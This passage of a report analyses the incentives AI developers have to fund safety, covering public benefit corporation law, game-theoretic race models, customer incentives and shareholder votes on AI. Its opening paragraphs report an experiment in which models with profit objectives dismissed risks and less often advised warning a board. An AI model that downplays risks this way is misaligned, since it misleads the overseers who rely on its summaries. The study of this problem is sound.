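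In a follow-up experiment on four models, So also compared profit with safety as an objective. This experiment measured how often a model accepted the expert's reassurance, rather than how often it advised telling the board. A profit objective raised the rate by 8.3 points. A safety objective raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. An objective that combined profit and safety raised it by 6.4 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. From these results, So concludes that models dismiss risks because of the kind of objective they get, and not simply because they get one.

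Some of the fall in warnings to the board, from 74.4% to 60.5%, may come from the wording of the instructions rather than the profit objective. In the main experiment, both profit instructions also included a sentence saying that the model would be judged on correctly sorting routine matters from serious ones. The follow-up removed this sentence and still found that a profit objective made models more dismissive, but it gives no figures for warnings to the board.

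When a danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, all the models reported it, whatever their instructions. In a small preliminary test, more reasoning reduced the effect on o4-mini from about 20 points to 3. The models tested are well behind the best available in late 2026, each trial used only one document, and none of the documents was about dangerous AI. The results give a board good reason to check the instructions of any AI tool that summarizes safety reports, but they provide little evidence about how human managers or directors behave.

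### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, a legal form that makes openly paying for public safety easier to defend. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic's outside lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, say this form "allows" the board to pursue all three together.

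This would help Anthropic's directors defend the $5 billion safeguard. They could write that it would cost shareholders $4 billion more than it returned, and that the benefit to the public justified the loss. They would still have to give some weight to shareholders' money, but would not have to claim that every safety measure pays for itself. The balancing duty also applies when a company is being sold, so they would have a good argument for refusing a higher bid from a reckless buyer.

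But the law does little to compel such spending. Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors must give to safety. They satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A board that considered a delay and rejected it because a competitor was close behind would probably pass this test.

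The public cannot enforce the duty either. Directors owe no legal duty to the people who benefit from the company's mission, and only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. For Anthropic, 2% would be worth about $28 billion at the offering price, while $2 million buys only about 24,000 shares. Going public therefore lets a much wider group of investors sue. Some might do so because they think the company takes too many risks, and others because it gives up too much profit in their view.

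Even if a suit succeeds, the directors might not have to pay anything. Unless the company's charter says otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest does not lose the usual protection against paying damages simply for failing to strike the right balance. A court could still order the company to change its conduct, but judges would probably hesitate to tell an AI developer when to release a model.

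McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that the law will do little to restrain it. They seem right about directors who do not want to spend more on safety, but they understate how useful the legal form is to directors who do, because it removes the strongest legal objection to that spending. Whether such directors get onto the board depends on who elects them, which is why Anthropic added a trust that can choose a majority of the board.

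### Pressure that does not come from the law

Directors may believe that the law is stricter than it is. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes Hart and Zingales's argument that boards think they have a duty to maximize shareholder value, and that this belief pushes companies toward profit even without a hostile bidder. Good legal advice could correct this mistake, but it would not remove a board's other reasons to hurry.

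One of these reasons is personal wealth. By the rough estimate given earlier, a six-week delay might lower Anthropic's value by about 1.1% and the value of each co-founder's shares by about $220 million, although the founders have pledged to give away most of their equity. Directors and executives at other developers also hold shares or receive part of their pay in them. Fiduciary law does not require companies to pay anyone this way.

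Directors can also lose their seats. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually replace a board without proving that it did anything wrong, so Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, could remove directors without going to court if they insisted on a delay. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for chips must also keep investors willing to fund it. The law permits this pressure but does not require directors to give in to it.

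Directors have somewhat more to fear from lawsuits if they ignore a danger than if they approve an expensive delay. Boeing's shareholders won a $237.5 million settlement by arguing that the board had given too little attention to safety. Shareholders who sued over a well-documented decision to wait would have to show that it had no rational business purpose, or that the directors had acted carelessly, selfishly or in bad faith.

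## Does competition lead AI developers to spend too little on safety?

Economists who have modeled AI races mostly conclude that competition leads developers to spend too little on safety, though the size of the effect depends on how much a lead over rivals is worth. A board that is legally free to delay a model and can afford to do so may still refuse because a competitor would use the time to get ahead, and the competitor's board may be refusing for the same reason.

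### A race between two companies

Suppose that two AI developers are competing for a market worth 100, and each must choose whether to be careful or to rush. A disaster would leave both with nothing. The figures are made up:

- If both are careful, each wins the market half the time, and the risk of disaster is 2%.
- If both rush, each still wins half the time, but the risk is 20%.
- If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time, and the risk is 11%.

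A company's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by its chance of winning and by the prize. Two careful companies can each expect 0.98 × 0.5 × 100, or 49. The other results are calculated the same way.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 49 | 17.8 |
| The company rushes | 71.2 | 40 |

Rushing gives a company the higher expected payoff in both columns. Each company therefore rushes and can expect 40, although each could have expected 49 if both had been careful. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others might, and all end up worse off. A promise to be careful would not hold, because either company could gain 22.2 by breaking it.

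Now suppose that a company that rushes alone wins only 52% of the time. If its rival is careful, a company can expect about 46.3 by rushing, which is less than the 49 it would get by being careful. If its rival rushes, it can expect 42.7 by being careful, which is more than the 40 it would get by rushing too. Each company therefore does better by being careful, whatever the other does. With these risks, companies have a reason to race only if rushing alone wins more than about 55% of the time.

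These figures leave out harm to the public, an externality that would lead companies to spend too little on safety even without a race.

### Why a close rival makes caution expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of the race. Any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

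In this model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose one of n teams reduces its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The team keeps cutting safety until the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

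When μ and e both equal 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams care half as much about losing, they take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. Doubling μ has the same effect, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. This matches the change from 80% to 52% in the two-company game.

The race gets more dangerous when teams know more about each other. If every team's skill is public, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% in the same example, because the leading team can see when a rival is close behind and cuts back on safety to stay ahead. This result depends on the model's unrealistic assumption that each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real companies can watch a rival and change course.

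### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, look for ways out of the race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They treat safety as a collective action problem, which means that companies would all do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the two-company game:

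- High trust: each company expects the other to be careful.
- Shared upside: both do well if both are careful. Each can expect 49.
- Low exposure: a careful company loses little if its rival rushes. In the game it loses a lot, because it gets 17.8 when it could have had 40 by rushing too.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by rushing while its rival is careful. In the game it gains 22.2.
- Shared downside: both do badly if both rush. Each can expect only 40.

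In the original game, trust would not help, because rushing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to be careful. But suppose that fines and lost customers reduce what a company gets by rushing alone from 71.2 to 45. Being careful is then better if the rival is careful, but rushing is still better if the rival rushes, so a company should be careful only if it is at least 85% sure that its rival will be. If a careful company could also quickly catch up with a rival that rushed, so that it could expect 35 in that case instead of 17.8, it would need to be only 56% sure. Trust therefore matters most when companies gain little by rushing alone, and they need less of it when a rival's rushing does them little harm.

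Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Their analysis assumes that companies care only about profit. They consider this a worst case and don't believe it is true, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-seeking can make them become so.

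### More computing power and more competitors

When AI developers sell shares, much of the money goes to computing power, which both safety research and capability research need. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that whether more money makes a developer safer depends on how much harder safety becomes as models improve.

In their model, each company buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning. The odds that the company avoids a disaster are s = A × X^α × p^(−θ), where X is the computing power it uses for safety, p is the performance of its AI, and θ measures how much each gain in performance makes safety harder to achieve. Performance grows with the computing power used for it, raised to the power β. If the companies are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a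 disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β.

For example, suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, so α and β are both 0.5, and that a company doubles the computing power for each. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 19%. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real models, so we can't determine from their work whether this year's share sales made AI safer.

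They also examine what happens if someone subsidizes one company's computing power. A large enough subsidy makes the race safe, because the other companies can no longer compete and the favored one can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, even if the recipient is somewhat more cautious than its rival, because the rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. Investors who back the more careful developer could therefore unintentionally increase the danger. The three researchers tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

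*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few competitors.

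In a large enough market, companies keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's owners would gain 100 from winning the race and lose 200 in a disaster. If the company stays out, there is a 60% chance that its rivals cause a disaster, so its owners' expected loss is 120. If it joins, the risk rises to 62%, but it has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no disaster, which reduces the expected loss to about 111. Joining is the better choice, although the owners would much prefer that nobody raced. This could explain how the head of an AI developer can sincerely warn about a disaster while building the technology that might cause it.

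In some models, not every additional competitor adds danger. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and further ones make everyone less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues find a similar exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. A second competitor increases the danger in most of these models, but the results vary more for a fifth or sixth.

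### When rivals can see each other slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why such an agreement is hard.

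In their model, two companies advance until they choose to stop, and neither can restart. If each immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. Each is willing to stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and then want to stop too. If the companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may keep going until there is a disaster. A company that thinks its rival would never stop also has little reason to stop itself. Faster detection can do harm, since a company that expects to find out quickly may wait for its rival to stop first.

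*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models companies that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI model is ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

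The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while companies race. A company that races makes 1 − g more progress in each period than one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below this value, racing together is more profitable than slowing down together, so the companies race. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is more profitable even if the rival never does, so constant racing cannot last. Between the two values, the companies could settle into either racing together or slowing down together.

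With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, companies that expect each other to slow down will do so, and companies that expect a race will race. If faster safety research raised g to 0.75, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 would then rule out constant racing, as long as the hazard did not depend on how far the companies were ahead of safety. Better safety research can therefore make companies more willing to slow down, as well as making each model safer.

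Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company could race for some time with models it used only internally before its rival noticed. In the middle range, the companies can keep cooperating only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could help. Their advice is the opposite of what the 2013 model implies because, in their model, a company that learns about a rival's progress can respond, and the threat of that response discourages cheating.

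In this model a greater danger eventually slows the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that competitors race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". If a disaster would hit every company equally, whoever causes it, a company loses the same amount whether it moves first or is overtaken, so the disaster doesn't affect its choice. The disagreement seems to be about whether a company can lower the risk by slowing down. It can if its rival also slows down, but if the rival will go ahead anyway, a company that waits faces much the same danger with less chance of winning.

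### What a month of delay is worth

The models so far show the direction of competition's effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate its size. Gan studies three AI developers from the time AI can automate machine learning engineering to the time it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up further research.

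The danger grows with every month that a capable model is in use and with every step to a more capable model. Safety research reduces both sources of danger. At the assumed rate, a year of it removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. Going slower allows more safety research before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means more months of danger from existing models. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the extra research is much larger than the danger added by the delay. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add danger, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

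Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and calls the total H. The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. When three companies race with half their computing power in capability research, that value is 8.3%, so one more month would lower H by 0.083 and the chance of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

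Gan explains why companies that race do not take that extra month. A company that delays by a month on its own loses about 0.25% of its expected value because its profits arrive later, and another 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the market. In return it gets only a third of the month's value, because its own model causes only a third of the industry's danger. It will therefore delay only if the month is worth more than about 8.3%, three times its total loss of 2.75%.

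A rule that binds every competitor changes this calculation. If all three companies delay together, none falls behind, so the only cost is the 0.25% each loses because its profits arrive later. All three models become less dangerous, so each company gets the month's full value. The companies would therefore accept any month worth more than 0.25%, about one thirty-third of what a company would require while racing.

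The table shows where the companies end up. Gan doesn't give the period length for the second row, but it follows from the paper's formula.

| Situation | Computing power in capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own speed adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
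| They choose separately, but speed does not help win the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in this table is the one that earns the three companies the most money in total. That total leaves out harm to anyone else, so a government that counted the public's losses could want the companies to go even slower.

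The gap between 75% and 6% has two causes. Companies compete to lead the market, and each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap. If the externality is removed first, competition accounts for only 39% of the gap, so its average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including a better chance of leading the market.

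### Where these numbers come from

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, and his model produces the 69 months and the 6%. Both assumptions come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as do the number of companies and the judgment that strict safety rules would lower the risk to 40%. He also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and that the contest decides half the industry's final value. He then makes the contest just strong enough for companies to choose to put that much computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for real companies to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

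If the chance of disaster at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would still lower the risk to about 4%. The contest would then account for 44% of the gap on average, less than the externality would.

The calculation fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no strength of contest then makes companies settle on a 50% share. But the case for a common rule still holds. With a nine-month period and the original strength of contest, companies race as fast as the model allows and face a 77% risk, compared with about 10% under a common rule.

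The calculation also fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%. A month of delay then reduces the danger so little that companies would put more than half their computing power into research even without competition. This is a serious limit, because in surveys Gan cites, the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Development at full speed should be more dangerous than what those surveys asked about, so the answers do not show that the model fails. But someone who thinks the danger is small should not rely on the model's split between the two forces.

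Gan also leaves out what companies earn from customers in the meantime. Lost sales made up most of the earlier cost estimate for a six-week delay. Including revenue could make delay more expensive, or it could lead companies to move chips from research to paying customers. The 0.06% share is therefore best read as "almost stop for several years" rather than as a target for boards.

### One company's restraint and a common rule

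If one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule by itself, its rivals reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the careful company's own model being less dangerous, since by Gan's formula the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not responded.

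Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about rivals. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and by speeding up if it is smaller. A board can't know in advance how rivals will respond, but it can be more confident that slowing down will make its own AI model safer.

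Each board has to give up much less if a rule applies to every company. In the two-company game, a ban on rushing raises each company's expected payoff from 40 to 49, so both should welcome it. Directors who would reject a six-week delay for their own company alone might accept one that also applied to every rival, because it would not put their company behind. As UChicago Harris points out, this gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

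The rule has to limit speed, or set a safety standard that companies cannot offset by going faster. Gan tests a requirement that every company put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%. Racing companies respond by shifting computing power from customers to capability research, which rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster falls only to 54%, while the same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

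In Gan's model, one other way to remove the incentive to race is for every company to publish its capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some results, and competitors abroad would read everything published.

A common rule also has weaknesses. Someone has to check that companies follow it, because a company gains as much by secretly breaking a rule as by breaking a promise. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh worry that regulation would mainly protect the profits of today's leading companies. Governments may also be reluctant to slow their own developers if they think other countries will not do the same, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rule that covered only American companies could lower the danger among them but leave each board worried about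 a rival in China.

### How far to trust the models

A lead in AI may not last long enough to be worth much, which would make speed less important. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn what customers want. When competition in Gan's model is half as strong, racing companies put only 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 49%.

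But short leads can also keep up the pressure. Recent models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so a developer that stops releasing new ones could soon lose sales even if no rival wins permanently. Short leads are therefore a strong objection to theoretical models in which the first company to finish takes everything, but a weaker one to the general worry that competition reduces spending on safety, because companies can also race to stay ahead.

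Another objection is that safety and ability may improve together. Jensen and colleagues allow for this and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. When better performance makes safety easier, companies have little or nothing to gain by cutting back on safety. This is more likely to be true of reliability than of protection against rare disasters.

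When safety research becomes more productive, companies may give up some of the safety gain to develop AI faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of disaster from 75% to 63% if companies kept developing AI at the same speed. But racing companies respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research, so the chance of disaster falls only to 66%.

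The most serious weakness is that nobody has fitted any of these models to what AI developers do. The numbers in them are assumptions or illustrations. The models also mostly represent companies as caring only about their own returns, while real directors and employees may also want to avoid hurting people. Most of the models assume from the start that going faster reduces safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

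The models differ on whether competitors slow down when one developer does. Direct evidence would have to come from observing how companies respond to each other, and Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone its next training run gives outsiders a chance to do that.

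## When do customers and investors reward safety?

Competition could push AI developers toward safety if customers preferred safer models or investors paid more for safer companies. Customers pay for safety when they would suffer without it. There is much less evidence that customers or shareholders will pay to prevent disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

### How customers pay for a safer model

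Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how selfish companies can end up paying for safety. In this economic model, one AI developer, the provider, sells access to its AI to several companies that compete with each other. Suppose they are travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider's does not. The companies make their decisions in this order:

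1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to pay for itself.
4. The agencies compete for travelers by choosing how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with perfectly trained AI, b measures how expensive accidents are, N is the amount of useful safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. An agency's own data counts in full toward N. The provider's data counts for less because it fits the agency's business less closely, but it helps every agency.

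Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. For example, by Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, each aims for about 53% more safety data than would be best for the industry. But competition also lowers profits, so adding agencies can reduce the amount each one invests.

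The provider may spend too little on safety. It gains from safety only through the higher fees agencies will pay for AI that saves them money, and bargaining leaves part of that saving with the agencies. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, captures half of each agency's gain, and has safety data whose usefulness to the agencies grows with the square root of its amount. It then collects about a quarter as much of this data as would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, so their chatbots are just as safe, but each agency pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. They would be better off jointly paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately.

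If only the provider could do the safety work, it would spend too little on it in some cases and too much in others, compared with what the industry would want. With the same numbers and two agencies, it would collect about 24% less data than the industry would want. With five agencies, it would collect about 11% more, because stronger competition makes each agency value safety more.

Tsoy expects similar results if there are several providers, or if agencies can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These alternatives lower the fees a provider can charge, but not its reward for making its AI safer. An agency that switched to an open-weight model would usually have a less safe chatbot, since no provider would do extra safety work for it.

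Tsoy's model covers frequent, smaller errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This severely limits its use to a board deciding whether to pay for protection against disasters, because every incentive in the model begins with a loss to a paying customer. A travel agency has little reason to pay a higher fee for its chatbot to keep the same AI from helping a stranger build a weapon. The provider therefore has little to gain from its customers by preventing such misuse, even if they all care a lot about errors in their own chatbots.

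### What business customers seem to want

Anthropic is a useful test case because it depends heavily on business customers and has built much of its public image on safety. Its prospectus presents the company's unusual corporate structure as part of its commitment to safe and responsible AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that the company has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

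Anthropic's reputation for caution hasn't stopped it from selling to businesses, but these figures don't show that the reputation helped. In its earlier article on the share sale, Axios attributes Anthropic's lead largely to the company's early focus on business customers.

Warnings about danger can also work as advertising, because a buyer who hears that a model is dangerous also learns that it is powerful, and may choose it for that reason. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who see Anthropic's public statements as scaremongering as a form of marketing. Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as too dangerous for public release, then two months later released Fable, a version with safeguards.

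Many buyers seem to care a lot about price. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models is "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open-source models are just as good. A consultant described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In its prospectus, Anthropic advertises that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. These examples don't show how many customers have left, or whether the cheaper models have weaker safeguards. But a company that switches to save money may lose some protection without making a decision about safety.

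Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* identifies both cost and trust as important to business buyers. Trust can include whether a developer keeps customers' data private and whether its AI does only what they asked. A bank could care about both and still have no opinion on how well the developer tests its AI for biological weapons risks.

Some safety measures may drive customers away. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models were less useful relative to competitors', and also mentions problems with how Fable retains customers' data. Keeping data can help a developer detect misuse, but many businesses want their data deleted quickly. If the retention rules were a safeguard, they may have reduced Anthropic's sales. Refusing harmless questions more clearly gives customers a reason to try another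 product. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes AI less useful, so the model leaves out this problem.

A reputation for safety could also help a developer hire. Skilled researchers are scarce, and one who worries about AI might accept less money to work for a careful company. But high pay, plentiful computing power or the chance to work on the most capable models may also attract that researcher, so a developer's success in hiring is weak evidence of its safety. Employees don't always push for caution either. At OpenAI in 2023, they sided with Sam Altman against the board.

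### How shareholders have voted on AI risks

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but most are advisory, so a board can ignore one even if it wins. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 27.9% support in 2026, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026).

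The averages understate outside investors' interest because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that the holders of Alphabet's ten-vote shares cast all their votes against each proposal. If some of those holders abstained or voted in favor, support among other shareholders was lower than estimated.

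A similar estimate is possible for Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes. If he voted against a proposal that got 10.2% overall, at least 26% of the other votes were in favor. Amazon and Apple need no adjustment because no founder controls them. The table gives the main results.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor | Estimate without founder-class shares |
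|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it | 37.5% | |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on whether AI and data centers will affect its emissions targets | 18.4% | |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on its oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on risks from improper use of data in AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
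| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Support for the proposals on data and misinformation at Alphabet therefore looks ordinary or better once the founders' votes are removed, but support for changing how the board oversees AI still looks low. Alphabet's directors replied that they already had the technical knowledge and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. Some investors may also have worried about overloading the audit committee.

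The Apple result, the highest in the table, comes from PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American labor unions, filed the proposal. In Sustainable Investor's *Apple AI proposal galvanises investors* (2024), a manager at the investment company abrdn called the level of support encouraging. A year later, Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal about how the company acquires and uses data for AI, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's board gets what it wants at the annual shareholders meeting* (2025).

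Alphabet's shareholders voted down three AI proposals in 2025, on free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). PRI lists 14.3% support for an independent study of how Google's AI-driven advertising affects human rights.

Microsoft shareholders rejected three proposals on AI's risks to the business in December 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*. In December 2025, after protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology, two human rights proposals won more than a quarter of the votes. The other four outside proposals, some of which concerned AI, received far less support, according to GeekWire.

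Most of these proposals asked for a report, which is cheap, and none asked a company to delay a model or spend a fixed amount on safety. A vote in favor therefore doesn't show that an investor would give up profit. The drop in average support since 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the proposals changed from year to year.

Companies can also keep proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude twelve in 2025, and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, agreed to only five. The regulator then stopped reviewing such requests. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote. A company may also refuse to hold another vote on a proposal that got less than 5% the first time. The proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet fell below this limit, even though it may have had 11.5% support among shareholders other than the founders. Founders'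 votes can therefore defeat a proposal and also keep its subject off later ballots.

The next round of proposals is partly about whether AI makes enough money. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking how much revenue their AI spending must bring in to earn a competitive return. In the Amazon proposal, SOC Investment Group (2026) points out that the company spent $42 billion more cash than it generated over the previous twelve months. Its shares fell 7% after capital spending exceeded analysts' estimates by nearly $19 billion. Investors who object to this spending could unintentionally slow AI development if a company responded by buying fewer chips, but they could also make a board more anxious to release models quickly and show a return.

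### Why funds that own the whole market rarely act

Some investors have a financial reason to care about the harm an AI developer does to outsiders. A large pension fund or index fund may be a universal owner, meaning that it owns shares in nearly every listed company. If one company saves money by damaging others, the fund gains on its shares in that company but loses on its shares in the rest. It may therefore want the company to pay to prevent the damage, even if the company's profits fall.

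The safeguard in the earlier example is worth $10 billion to the world but at most $1 billion to the developer's own shareholders. If half the damage from a disaster would fall on listed companies, including the developer, the safeguard is worth $5 billion to those companies as a group. If it costs $4 billion, a fund that owns 2% of each company would pay $80 million through its shares in the developer and gain $100 million across all its holdings, so it should vote for the safeguard. A shareholder who owns only the developer's stock should vote against it.

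A universal owner may also lose less when one developer delays a model, since some of the lost customers will go to rivals it owns shares in. It has more to lose if the whole industry slows down, because it owns shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that expect to profit from AI. It would support a general slowdown only if it thought the danger outweighed those profits, and it would still ignore harm to people that did not affect its investments.

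Norway's sovereign wealth fund comes close to acting on this argument. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the fund backed an effort by investors managing $1.15 trillion to make Alphabet explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Asking for this information is much less demanding than asking Alphabet to delay a model. At Alphabet's June 2026 shareholder meeting, a proposal on how the company handles data from users and cloud customers got 6% of the votes, or an estimated 18.5% excluding founder-class shares.

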